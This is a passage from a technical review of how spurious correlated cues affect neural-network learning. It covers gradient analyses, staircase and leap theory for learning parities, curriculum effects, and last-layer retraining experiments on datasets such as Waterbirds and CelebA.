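1 / (1 + e^(−γ)) = ρ, and therefore γ = log(ρ / (1 − ρ)).

The left-hand side of the first equation is the probability the network assigns to the cue being right. The loss is therefore lowest when this probability equals the cue's actual reliability. At ρ = 0.9, γ is log 9, or about 2.2. At ρ = 0.5, γ is 0, so the best predictor ignores the cue.

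### Why the core gradient shrinks to 4ρ(1 − ρ)

Now suppose one part of the network has settled on this output, while the rest still outputs about zero and has yet to learn the core feature. Each example's gradient on the rest of the network is scaled by 1 / (1 + e^margin). This factor is 1 − ρ for a majority example, whose margin is γ, and ρ for a minority example, whose margin is −γ.

In a set of 1,000 examples at ρ = 0.9, the 900 majority examples each push with strength 0.1, and the 100 minority examples each push with strength 0.9. Each group contributes 90, for a total of 180. With no correlated cue, all 1,000 examples would have margin 0 and push with strength 0.5, for a total of 500. The ratio is 180 / 500 = 0.36.

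Total push is not quite the same thing as the gradient on the core weights, because the pushes could partly cancel or point at the wrong bits. They do neither. Write G for the quantity whose average over examples gives the gradient on a core weight when every example has the same strength. With the cue in place, the gradient is

ρ · (1 − ρ) · (average of G over agreeing strings) + (1 − ρ) · ρ · (average of G over disagreeing strings).

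Each term multiplies a group's share of the data by the strength of its push. The two products are equal, and an equal mixture of agreeing and disagreeing strings is the uniform distribution, so the sum is 2ρ(1 − ρ) times the uniform average of G. With no correlated cue, the gradient is ½ times the same average, so the cue multiplies the gradient by 4ρ(1 − ρ).

| ρ | Best cue-only γ | Push of a majority example | Push of a minority example | Core gradient relative to ρ = 0.5 |
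|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

According to this calculation, once the network has learned the cue, the majority group contributes exactly as much to learning the core feature as the minority group does. Each majority example has a weaker effect, but there are correspondingly more of them.

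The calculation also explains the runs at ρ = 0.99. The gradient is smaller than at ρ = 0.5, but it still favors the core bits over irrelevant bits in the same proportion. The network therefore learns the core feature more slowly, but does learn it given enough fresh examples.

The sampling noise, however, shrinks less than the gradient. The noise scales with the square root of the average squared push, which is 0.09 at ρ = 0.9, compared with 0.25 without a correlated cue. The noise therefore falls to 60% of its value without the cue, while the gradient falls to 36%. To keep the same signal-to-noise ratio for the core bits, the network needs about 2.8 times as many examples per step. This fits the finding that the cue does lasting harm when the data set is limited.

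The expression 4ρ(1 − ρ) does not depend on the cue's complexity. Qiu and colleagues argue that simpler cues do more harm because a network learns them sooner and so spends more of its training with the smaller gradient. If this were the only reason, making a cue simpler should stop mattering once the network learns it in a small fraction of the total time. A cue nearly as hard as the core feature should also do little harm, since it would reduce the gradient only towards the end. But they measured substantial delays with such cues, larger than this explanation would suggest.

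The factor also changes during training. Qiu and colleagues calculated how much the cue slows learning once the network has some confidence in the core feature and has adjusted its confidence in the cue to match. At ρ = 0.9, their formula gives a factor of 0.36 when the core part still outputs zero and about 0.55 when it has a margin of 2. The cue therefore slows learning most at the beginning, before the network has found the core bits.

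### What the derivation takes for granted

The three steps describe three moments in training, but the derivation does not prove that ordinary training passes from one to the next. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not offer an end-to-end analysis. In the first step, the hidden layer gets one large update and then stays fixed, whereas in their experiments they trained both layers together in many small updates. The first step also assumes particular starting weights and parities of even degree.

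The third step relies on the network splitting cleanly into a part that has learned the cue perfectly and a part that has learned nothing. The experiments partly support this, because most neurons specialised in either the cue bits or the core bits. But Qiu and colleagues expect it would be hard to prove that the two groups stay separate.

The derivation also assumes that the network finishes learning the cue before it starts on the core feature. This is reasonable for the parity runs, where the cue correlation rose early and the core correlation stayed near zero for a long time. In the staircase runs, however, the network learned parts of both features at the same time. The cue slowed those runs too, so the delay also occurs when the assumption fails.

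Later theory has filled part of the gap. LaBonte and Muthukumar studied a two-layer ReLU network learning a 2-bit parity in the presence of a 1-bit cue, with both layers trained together by ordinary SGD. They proved that the network learns the cue first, exponentially fast, and that it still gets almost every minority example wrong at the point where it would have learned the parity without the cue. The result about minority examples requires the minority group's share of the data to shrink towards zero as the number of input bits grows. For a constant ρ such as 0.9, they offer only preliminary evidence. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that networks learn a cue faster than the core feature early in training, but again in the neural tangent kernel regime.

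The optimizer may also matter. Qiu and colleagues used SGD in all their Boolean experiments. SGD's steps are proportional to the gradient, so a gradient 0.36 times as large shrinks the step by the same factor. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, which should cancel part of a uniform reduction. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks on the staircase data with both optimizers and compared them at the same training loss. The networks trained with Adam had a markedly higher decoded core correlation, while those trained with SGD relied heavily on the cue.

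## Second view: easy correlated features speed up hard ones

Qiu and colleagues measured the delay with a cue that shares no bits with the core feature. The second view is based on cases where the easy feature is a step toward learning the hard one. Its supporters have shown experimentally that networks quickly learn functions they otherwise can't learn when the target or the inputs also contain easier features built from the same bits.

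### Staircases

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, trained a network with five layers of 40 ReLU neurons on each of two functions of 30 random bits, using SGD on the squared loss. One function was the parity x1x2…x10. The other was the ten-term staircase x1 + x1x2 + … + x1x2…x10, whose last term is that parity. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no measurable progress on the parity alone.

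The failure is unsurprising, since there are about 30 million parities of degree 10 on 30 bits. The success is harder to explain, because a network that has learned the staircase has also learned the parity. Abbe and colleagues tracked the correlation between the network's output and each of the ten products. The correlations rose one after another in order of degree, from x1 to the ten-bit product.

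The theorem by Abbe and colleagues covers any function in which every term of two or more bits contains another term with one bit fewer. The time and the number of examples needed to learn such a function grow only polynomially with the number of inputs and terms. But the proof concerns an unusual network, with sparse random connections and neurons that square their inputs, trained one neuron at a time, layer by layer. Abbe and colleagues also conjecture that ordinary networks can't learn a long staircase if its lower steps are removed.

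Here the target is the sum itself, while Qiu and colleagues use the sign of the sum as the label. Taking the sign does not remove the steps. For three terms, the sign equals ½(x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 − x1x3), which still contains x1, x1x2 and x1x2x3, each adding one bit to the term before it.

Later work confirms that parities without such steps are hard. The usual lower bounds show only that a given training method fails on some parity, so a particular parity could still be easy. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that gradient descent with small perturbations fails to train a one-hidden-layer ReLU network on any fixed parity above a minimal size.

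### How one learned term exposes the next

The gradient shows why the order matters. With the squared loss, a training step changes a ReLU neuron's weight on bit j in proportion to the average of

(y − h(x)) · xⱼ,

where y is the target, h(x) is the network's output, and the average counts inactive examples as zero. Suppose that y = x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 and that the network still outputs about zero.

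For bit 1, the product y · x1 equals 1 + x2 + x2x3, which averages 1, so the weight on x1 starts to grow immediately. For bit 2, the product y · x2 equals x1x2 + x1 + x1x3, which averages 0 because its average is +1 among examples with x1 = +1 and −1 among examples with x1 = −1. At the start of training, the neuron is active about equally often in both halves, so the weight on x2 gets no consistent push.

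Once the neuron has a large weight on x1, it is active mostly when x1 = +1. The contributions from the x1 = +1 and x1 = −1 halves of the data then no longer cancel, so the weight on x2 grows as well. This signal remains after the network has fit the first term, x1. The remaining error is x1x2 + x1x2x3, and its product with x2 still averages +1 when x1 = +1 and −1 when x1 = −1.

The network can learn bit 3 only after bit 2. Among examples with x1 = +1, the average of y · x3 is still 0, but among those with x1 = x2 = +1 it is 1. A neuron that is active mainly when x1 = x2 = +1 therefore gets a gradient on its x3 weight.

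The parity x1x2x3 has no easier part that the network can learn first. Even a neuron that responded only to x1 would not help, because when x1 = +1 the label is x2x3, which is uncorrelated with x2 and with x3. The network has to rely on the weak signals from its random initial weights.

A gap in the middle of a staircase has the same effect. With y = x1 + x1x2x3, the network learns x1 quickly. But when x1 = +1, the target is 1 + x2x3, and neither x2 nor x3 alone correlates with it, so the network has to find both bits together.

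### The merged-staircase condition

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, turned this reasoning into a test of which functions a network can learn efficiently. A target written as a sum of products of bits has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one bit that no earlier term contains. The function x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x1x2x3x4 has the property, because the first four terms contain every bit in the last. It fails the 2021 condition, because it has no three-bit term contained in the four-bit one. The function x1 + x1x2 + x3x4 fails both conditions, because x3 and x4 first appear together.

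In their main result, Abbe and colleagues train wide two-layer networks by SGD with fresh examples and the squared loss. The target depends on a fixed number of bits, and the number of examples is proportional to n, the number of inputs (d in these papers). Each weight starts at a size of about 1/√n, so for large n the few weights on relevant bits effectively start at zero. If the target lacks the merged-staircase property, some of those weights stay at zero, and the error never falls below a fixed positive value. If the target has the property, the network can learn it for almost every choice of coefficients in the sum.

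The exceptions come from symmetry. Swapping x1 with x2 and x3 with x4 leaves the target x1 + x2 + x1x3 + x2x4 unchanged. The limiting dynamics preserve this symmetry, so the weights on x1 and x2 stay equal, as do those on x3 and x4. The network therefore cannot give x1x3, which is in the target, more weight than x2x3, which is not. Slightly different coefficients would break the symmetry.

The positive half of the theorem is further from practice than the negative half. Its proof assumes that the two layers are trained in turn and that the activation is a polynomial of degree 2^(8P), where P is the number of relevant bits. For three bits, that degree is about 17 million. For plain staircases such as x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, the proof allows much more ordinary smooth activations. Abbe and colleagues also trained a network with 100 inputs and 100 neurons on a four-term staircase, and it learned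 the terms in order of degree, closely following the predicted curves.

A linear method, which fits output weights on top of fixed features, needs on the order of n^k examples to learn any function containing a product of k bits, whether or not the smaller products are present. The staircase therefore helps only a learner that changes its hidden layer during training.

### Leap: how large a step is

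Most functions are neither perfect staircases nor isolated parities, so Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure the size of the largest step. For a given ordering of the target's terms, they count the bits in each term that appear in no earlier term, and take the largest count. The leap of the function is the smallest such value over all orderings. A function with the merged-staircase property has leap 1, and a parity of degree k has leap k.

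| Function | Best order of terms | New bits at each term | Leap | Conjectured steps | Conjectured total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 | as written | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | n | n² |
| x1 + x1x2x3x4 + x2x3 | x1, x2x3, x1x2x3x4 | 1, 2, 1 | 2 | n | n² |
| x1x2x3 | only one term | 3 | 3 | n² | n³ |

The middle function shows why the definition uses the best order of terms. In the order written, its second term adds three bits at once, which would make the leap 3. Taking x2x3 before that term spreads those bits over two terms.

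The last two columns follow Abbe and colleagues' conjecture for fully connected networks trained on fresh examples with the squared loss. Under this conjecture, learning a function of leap L takes n^max(L−1, 1) steps, up to logarithmic factors. Each step updates n weights per neuron, so total time grows as n^max(L, 2). The conjecture puts leaps 1 and 2 in the same class because it ignores logarithmic factors. The 2022 theorem separates them because it allows only a fixed multiple of n examples.

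The conjecture implies that adding one intermediate term to the target can greatly speed up learning. The six-bit parity x1x2x3x4x5x6 has leap 6 and should take about n⁵ steps. Adding x1x2x3 to the target reduces the leap to 3 and the steps to about n². For n = 100, that is ten thousand steps instead of ten billion, ignoring constants.

### Why the learning curve has plateaus

Abbe and colleagues derive the exponent L − 1 for inputs drawn from a normal distribution. Let α be the size of a neuron's weights on the L bits of a product, which starts at about 1/√n. The expected gradient on each of these weights is proportional to α^(L−1), because it depends on the product of the other L − 1 weights. With learning rate η, α therefore grows at a rate of about η · α^(L−1). When L is at least 3, α takes about n^((L−2)/2) / η steps to reach a constant size, and nearly all of that time is spent on the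 early growth.

The learning rate η cannot be too large, because each step also adds a random error of about η. Over T steps these errors build up to about η√T, which must stay below the starting value of 1/√n. The largest safe rate is therefore 1/√(nT). Substituting this into the growth time gives T ≈ n^((L−2)/2) · √(nT), so T ≈ n^(L−1).

This growth law also explains the shape of the learning curve. With L = 4, the push is proportional to α³, which is 0.001 at α = 0.1 and 0.125 at α = 0.5. The loss barely changes while the weights are small and then falls suddenly. In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained 300 neurons on 100 random bits with the target

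x1 + x1x2…x5 + x1x2…x9 + x1x2…x14,

whose terms add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits. The test error fell in four drops separated by plateaus. The network found x1 in about n steps, each of the next two terms in about n³, and the last in about n⁴. In other experiments the plateaus became more pronounced as they raised the number of inputs from 50 to 400.

The proven results are narrower. The upper bound on training time covers normally distributed inputs and sums of nested products, with smooth activations, layer-by-layer training and a rule that keeps the weights from growing too large. The lower bound covers noisy learners that can measure only correlations with the target. It grows as n^L for random bits but only as n^(L/2) for normal inputs. The two bounds therefore do not match in either setting, and for random bits the conjecture about sums of products rests on the experiments.

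A small leap also does not guarantee fast learning when the target depends on many bits. Abbe and colleagues give the example of a sum that contains every relevant bit separately, plus one large parity of some of those bits. Its leap is 1, and a network will quickly find which bits matter, but learning the parity on those bits may still be slow. Even with three relevant inputs, a two-layer network in one of their experiments quickly found the right inputs but then struggled to fit x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 on normally distributed data. A deeper network fitted it faster.

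### The loss function and repeated examples

The leap measures how hard a target is to learn for learners that use it only through its correlations with functions of the input. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) explains that training on the squared loss is of this kind because each gradient depends on the target only through such a correlation. Gradients of other losses may carry more information about the target. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) describes an earlier method for polynomials that transforms the target before measuring correlations, which reduces the leap to at most 2.

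For example, the function y = x1x2x3 + x2x3x4 has leap 3. Its square is 2 + 2x1x4, because the shared bits cancel. A learner that can measure correlations with y² finds the two-bit product x1x4. Each original term then adds only two new bits, so the leap falls from 3 to 2.

This shortcut does not work when the target is a ±1 label, because the label's square is always 1. The leap should therefore be a better guide to two-class tasks, including those with cues, than to tasks with numerical targets.

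Reusing examples may reduce the data needed. In the online setting, a function of leap 3 should need about n² examples. For training that passes repeatedly over one data set, Abbe and colleagues conjecture that n^max(L/2, 1) examples are enough for a function of leap L, which is n^1.5 at leap 3. They did not analyse this case and expected it to be harder.

### Inputs that supply the easy signal

So far the easy steps have been part of the target, but they can also come from the inputs when the target is a plain parity. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) studies a parity of odd degree k on non-uniform inputs. Half of the examples are uniformly random. In the other half, the k relevant bits are either all +1 or all −1, with equal probability, and the remaining bits are random.

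When k is odd and all the relevant bits are equal, their product equals each of them. Each relevant bit therefore matches the label on every example in this half of the data and on 50% of the uniform half, or 75% overall. Its correlation with the label is 0.5 however large k is, whereas on uniform data it is 0 for every k above 1. Each relevant bit behaves like a cue, but it is also an input to the core feature.

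In the proof, the first gradient step uses this correlation to give some neurons nearly equal weights on the relevant bits and near-zero weights on the others. Later steps combine these neurons into the parity, as in the theorem of Barak and colleagues. Daniely and Malach also show that no linear method on fixed features can learn the parity for every choice of relevant bits unless the number of features or the size of the weights grows exponentially with k.

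The theorem assumes exact gradients, averaged over the whole distribution, and requires k to be at most a constant times the tenth root of n. If that constant were 1, a three-bit parity would require n to be at least about 59,000. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) extends this kind of result to inputs built from hidden patterns, where the label is a parity of the patterns present. It also needs the input structure to provide a strong enough signal.

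### Showing biased inputs first

In Daniely and Malach's data, the unusual examples depend on which bits are relevant. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023) uses easy examples that can be identified without knowing the target. In a small share of the inputs, called sparse, each bit is +1 with high probability, and the rest of the inputs are uniformly random. The label is always the parity of the same k bits.

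Sparse inputs are informative because −1s are rare in them. Suppose 100 bits include a single −1. The label is −1 if that bit belongs to the parity and +1 if it does not, so one example settles whether the bit is relevant. More generally, if each bit has average value μ, the covariance between a relevant bit and the label is

μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1),

and the covariance for an irrelevant bit is 0. With μ = 0.98, so that each bit is −1 in 1% of cases, the covariance for a five-bit parity is about 0.037. At μ = 0 it vanishes.

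A network trained on the full mixture hardly benefits from this signal if sparse inputs are rare, because the uniform examples swamp it. Abbe and colleagues therefore used curriculum learning. They trained first on only the inputs with few −1s, then on everything.

They prove that when sparse inputs are rare enough, a two-layer network with k + 1 hidden neurons, and so a number of weights proportional to n, learns any parity of fixed degree k in about n steps with the curriculum. Without the curriculum, fully connected networks of similar size need at least about n² steps for parities of degree 6 or more, if fewer than about one input in n⁴ is sparse. This lower bound applies to gradient descent with added noise, not to ordinary SGD. It also assumes batches of order n⁸ examples when the share of sparse inputs is n^(−4), which is far too large for practical training.

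In experiments closer to practice, Abbe and colleagues trained all the layers of a network with four hidden layers on a five-bit parity of 100 inputs, with μ = 0.98 and ten random seeds. The curriculum made the biggest difference to the number of examples needed when 1% of inputs were sparse. When they drew fresh examples at every step, the number of steps needed with the curriculum hardly depended on the share of sparse inputs, whereas ordinary training slowed down as the share fell. When half of the inputs were sparse, ordinary training already provided enough of the signal, and the curriculum slowed learning.

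It also helped little when the target already contained an easy term:

| Target (100 inputs) | Effect of training on sparse inputs first |
|---|---|
| x1x2x3x4x5 + ½ x1x2x3x4x5x6 | faster learning, with fewer examples |
| x1x2x3x4x5 + ½ x6x7x8x9x10x11 | faster learning of the five-bit term only |
| ½ (x1x2 + x1x2x3x4x5x6) | hardly any gain |

Abbe and colleagues conclude that their curriculum mostly helps with the lowest-degree term. In the last function, x1x2 is easy to learn even without the curriculum. The slow part is finding the four additional bits of the longer term, and the sparse phase did little to speed that up. An easy signal early in training therefore does not speed up every later step.

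### Correlated latent variables

Bardone and Goldt (2024), in *Sliding Down the Stairs*, studied a case in which the easy and hard features lie in different directions of the input and only their values are correlated. They wanted to explain how networks that classify images quickly learn the complicated statistics they rely on, when in theory such statistics are hard to learn.

They describe the statistics by cumulants. The first cumulant of a data set is its mean, the second is its covariance, and higher-order cumulants describe patterns among three or more variables that the covariance misses. Their data have two classes. Inputs in one class are pure Gaussian noise in n dimensions. Inputs in the other differ from noise along three directions:

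- along m, the mean is shifted
- along u, a normally distributed variable λ adds extra variance
- along v, a variable ν that is +1 or −1 gives the inputs a non-Gaussian shape, while a rescaling keeps their variance the same as in the noise.

The direction u is the easy feature because it affects the covariance. The direction v is the hard feature because, when λ and ν are independent, it affects neither the mean nor the covariance, and a learner must detect it from fourth-order statistics. Bardone and Goldt then correlate the two features, for instance by setting ν to the sign of λ.

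For the theory, they drop the shift in the mean and train a single neuron on fresh examples. They count the examples needed for "weak recovery", the point where the overlap between the neuron's weights and a direction reaches a constant size. Learning u alone takes about n log² n examples, and learning v alone takes at least about n³. When both directions are present but λ and ν are independent, v is no easier to learn. When λ and ν are positively correlated, even weakly, n log² n examples are enough to learn both.

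The reason is visible in the loss. Write αu and αv for the neuron's overlaps with the two directions. While both are small, the loss is approximately a constant minus

a·αu² + b·αu·αv + c·αv⁴,

where a and c are positive, and b is positive only if λ and ν are positively correlated. The push on αv is therefore b·αu + 4c·αv³. With 128 inputs, both overlaps start at about 0.09, and the cube of 0.09 is about 0.0007. Without the correlation, the neuron has only the tiny cubic term to follow. With it, the growing overlap with u pulls the weights toward v as well. Tilting the two directions toward each other does not speed up learning in the same way, because the speed-up depends on the correlation between the variables.

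Bardone and Goldt trained ordinary two-layer networks with 512 ReLU neurons on 128-dimensional inputs and compared the networks' errors with those on Gaussian data of matching mean and covariance. The two errors separate once a network starts to use the non-Gaussian shape along v. This took over a million steps with independent variables and about ten thousand with correlated ones. With correlated variables, the long plateaus also disappeared, and the learning curve resembled that of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

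The correlation adds a term to the covariance that involves both u and v, which makes v detectable from the covariance. But Bardone and Goldt's network learned more than the covariance. A network that used only the covariance would do equally well on the matching Gaussian data, and theirs stopped doing so after ten thousand steps. They conclude that the covariance gives some neurons an initial overlap with v, which lets them learn the higher-order pattern much sooner.

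The proven speed-up is smaller than the simulated one. At the learning rate where the correlated case takes about n log² n examples, the analysis with independent variables does not rule out learning v in fewer than n³ steps. A fair comparison needs a lower rate, at which the correlated case takes about n² log² n examples and the independent case at least about n³. For 128 inputs, ignoring constants, the speed-up is then about fivefold. The proof for the correlated case also requires the neuron's starting overlaps with u and v to have the same sign, which happens in half of the runs. If the signs differ, the correlation may push both overlaps toward zero. The wide networks in the simulations did not have this problem, probably because some of their neurons start with matching signs.

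These results cover only the search for the two directions. Once the overlaps are large, the approximation of the loss breaks down, and Bardone and Goldt leave the rest of training to future work. Another of their experiments connects the search to the staircase results. It uses Gaussian inputs and a target that is a sum of separate functions of m·x, u·x and v·x. A network learned the three directions one at a time, with v last. Adding the product (u·x)(v·x) to the target made the network find v much sooner. This product has the same role as x1x2 in a staircase, because it links a direction the network has not yet found to one it can learn easily.

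## Third view: the core feature is learned anyway

The first two views concern how fast a network learns the core feature. The third is that standard training produces the core feature in the hidden layers with or without a spurious cue, and that the harm comes from the last layer giving the cue too much weight. If so, fixing a network that fails on minority examples requires new output weights but no change to the hidden layers.

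Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed this view in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They also proposed a fix, which is to retrain the last layer on a small held-out set in which every group is the same size. To build that set, they keep all the examples of the smallest group and sample the same number from each other group. They fit the new layer by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful neurons to zero, and average the weights over ten random balanced samples.

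### Accuracy before and after retraining

Kirichenko and colleagues used four standard data sets. Waterbirds consists of photographs of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The label is the type of bird, and the background matches it in 95% of the 4,795 training images. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the label is whether the person is blond and the cue is gender. Women make up 94% of the blond people but only about half of the others, so ρ is 0.55 even though the cue is very informative about one class. In MultiNLI, the label is whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither, and the cue is a negation word such as "never". In CivilComments, the label is whether an online comment is toxic, and the cue is a mention of a group defined by gender, race, religion or a similar trait.

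The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing group. The last column is for group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), a training method that focuses on the group with the highest loss and requires a group label for every training example.

| Data set | Standard training | After last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
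| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Retraining needs group labels only for the held-out set, yet it came within about three points of group DRO in every case. It lowered average accuracy by 0.7 to 4.9 points on data with the same mix of groups as the training set, where the cue is still useful.

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) then tested whether methods such as group DRO produce better hidden layers than standard training. If they do, their advantage should remain after the last layer of each network is retrained. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with group DRO and 68.8% with standard training. After retraining, it was 90.0% with group DRO and 91.1% with standard training. Across six data sets, no specialized method beat standard training by more than one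 or two points after the last layers were retrained. Retraining also did not improve the best group DRO networks, which suggests that group DRO works mainly by learning good last-layer weights.

### What pretraining contributes

The image networks in the table were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the text networks on books and Wikipedia. Both kinds may therefore have been able to recognise the core feature from the start.

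Izmailov and colleagues tested this by retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds. It reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 92.9% for the same network after training on Waterbirds. For a larger network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, which includes many of the bird species as classes, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds is a poor test of feature learning. But training on the task did improve the hidden layers on the other image sets, including satellite photographs and chest X-rays, which look little like ImageNet images.

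This weakens one of the most striking results for the third view. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on images that showed the birds against a plain grey background. If the network could already nearly tell the birds apart, it can hardly have needed many counterexamples to learn about them.

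Pretrained networks also provide little evidence about delay. Izmailov and colleagues found that training length had only a small effect on accuracy after retraining, as one would expect if the networks already represented most of the core feature at the first step.

Networks that start from random weights do much worse on Waterbirds than pretrained ones. Izmailov and colleagues found them uncompetitive there and on the satellite images, and Qiu and colleagues report that they fail to learn the core feature at all. We can't attribute this failure to the cue alone, because a few thousand photographs are also very little data for learning to recognise birds from scratch.

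### Networks trained from random weights

The best evidence without pretraining for the third view comes from domino images, like those Vasudeva and colleagues later used. Kirichenko and colleagues put a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the cue. The bottom half held the core feature, an image from one of three harder pairs: handwritten 7s and 9s, coats and dresses, or cars and trucks. They trained a 20-layer network from random weights for 500 epochs. At ρ = 0.95 and ρ = 0.99, a new last layer recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained without the cue.

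At ρ = 1, the original networks got 0% on the worst group, but retraining still gave high accuracy for the 7s and 9s and for the clothes. Retraining did not give high accuracy for the cars and trucks, where the cue and the core feature differed most in difficulty.

To check whether training on the task had put this information in the hidden layers, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the 0s and 1s alone and then fitted a new last layer to the bottom half. The hidden layers had never trained on the core task, yet these networks reached 92.5% on the 7s and 9s, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the cars and trucks. Features that are useful for one kind of image are often useful for another. The networks trained at ρ = 0.95 and 0.99 beat these figures on all three tasks, so they had learned something about the core feature. At ρ = 1, only the network for 7s and 9s clearly beat its figure,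 with 99%.

### What retraining does to the output weights

Qiu and colleagues looked inside their small Boolean networks to see why retraining works. Because most neurons specialise in one feature, the last layer can reduce the influence of the cue by shrinking the weights on one set of neurons. They compared the average output weights before retraining, after retraining on data that still contained the cue, and after retraining on balanced data:

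| Task and stage | Core neurons | Cue neurons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, before retraining | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.58 |
| Parity, retrained with the cue present | 0.57 | 0.16 | 3.56 |
| Parity, retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 57 |
| Staircase, before retraining | 1.38 | 0.77 | 1.79 |
| Staircase, retrained with the cue present | 0.17 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Staircase, retrained on balanced data | 0.17 | 0.01 | 17 |

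All the weights shrink because the new layer has a different overall scale, but on balanced data those of the cue neurons almost vanish.

Something similar happens in image networks, where we can't directly tell which neurons belong to which feature. Qiu and colleagues fitted one new last layer to predict the core feature and another to predict the cue. On Waterbirds, 135 neurons had sizeable weights for the core feature and 72 for the cue, but only 6 had them for both. Kirichenko and colleagues had also found that a Waterbirds network's output for a whole image is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone.

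Qiu and colleagues found that retraining helped most early in training, and that a small amount of balanced data gave most of the gain. A small amount is enough because the best cue-only output, log(ρ / (1 − ρ)), falls steeply as the first minority examples are added. Lowering ρ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces this output from 4.6 to 2.2, while lowering ρ from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces it only from 0.4 to 0.

The timing depends on whether the core part or the cue part of the network has the larger output. The two parts push in opposite directions on a minority example, so the prediction is right only if the core part's margin exceeds the cue part's. At ρ = 0.9, minimising the loss makes the two margins equal when the core part's margin is about 1.4. Before the core part reaches that margin, the network gets every minority example wrong, and new output weights can change many predictions. Afterwards, the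 predictions are already right, although the cue's weights remain.

### Cases where retraining recovers only part of the loss

If the whole fault lay in the output weights, retraining on balanced data would bring the network back to the score it reaches without a cue. On the two hard tasks that Qiu and colleagues built, in which the cue is nearly as difficult as the core feature, it did not:

| Task | Core correlation with no correlated cue | With the cue | With the cue, after retraining on balanced data |
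|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase, 60,000 examples | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Two-part images | 0.70 | 0.375 | 0.55 |

Retraining recovered about 30% of the loss on the staircase and about 54% on the images. The rest must come from the hidden layers.

Kirichenko and colleagues found the same limit in ImageNet networks, which tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. An ordinary network classified by shape in 21.4% of such cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised the share to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

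Qiu and colleagues suggest how the cue could do lasting harm to the hidden layers. Once a neuron's weights on the cue bits are large enough, the core bits no longer affect whether it is active, and the weights on the core bits get no gradient. These neurons can no longer help learn the core feature, so a small network may never learn it. This is an inference from a lemma, and they did not measure it. Their own network of 100 neurons was large enough to learn both features.

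### Where the harm sits in deep networks

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much each part of an image network contributes to the damage from shortcuts. They divided each of four kinds of network into six blocks, the last being the final linear layer. They used Waterbirds, CelebA, and a set of small photographs with a handwritten digit blended into one corner as a cue to the class. In the main experiments the cue was very strong, with ρ of about 0.996 on the two-class sets.

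To measure how much core information the first few blocks lose, Tsoy and Konstantinov train two copies of a network from the same starting weights on matching batches. One copy trains entirely on images with the cue. The other shares the first copy's early blocks, but its later blocks train on clean images, in which the cue is uninformative. If this second copy makes more errors on clean test images than a network trained wholly on clean images, the early blocks have lost core information that the later ones cannot restore. They call this core feature forgetting. Repeating the procedure with more and more shared blocks shows where in the network the loss arises. The later blocks adapt to the earlier ones throughout training, with the same optimizer and number of examples, so the result does not depend on how one refits a finished network.

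For pretrained networks, the final linear layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the extra errors, and the block before it for 11% to 30%. The first three blocks contributed almost nothing. In some cases, the cue was encoded much earlier in the network. In a small transformer, two early blocks accounted for about 80% of the encoding of the digit cue, whereas the last block before the final layer accounted for 59% of the encoding of gender in CelebA. No single block accounted for the whole effect, and Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shortcuts are spread throughout the network.

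The figure for the final layer matters most for the third view, because it means that clean training of only the output weights would remove between two thirds and nine tenths of the extra errors. But many extra errors can remain. On Waterbirds, a pretrained 18-layer network had an error rate of 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after training with the cue. The final layer accounted for 67% of the difference, so a clean final layer would still leave an error rate of about 7.4%, more than three times the clean rate.

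Tsoy and Konstantinov also trained this network from random weights. Its error rate was 7.1% on clean Waterbirds data, so it can learn the task without pretrained weights. With the cue in the data, the error rate was 36.7%, and a final layer trained on clean data would have reduced it only to about 17%.

### Decodable eventually, or decodable on time

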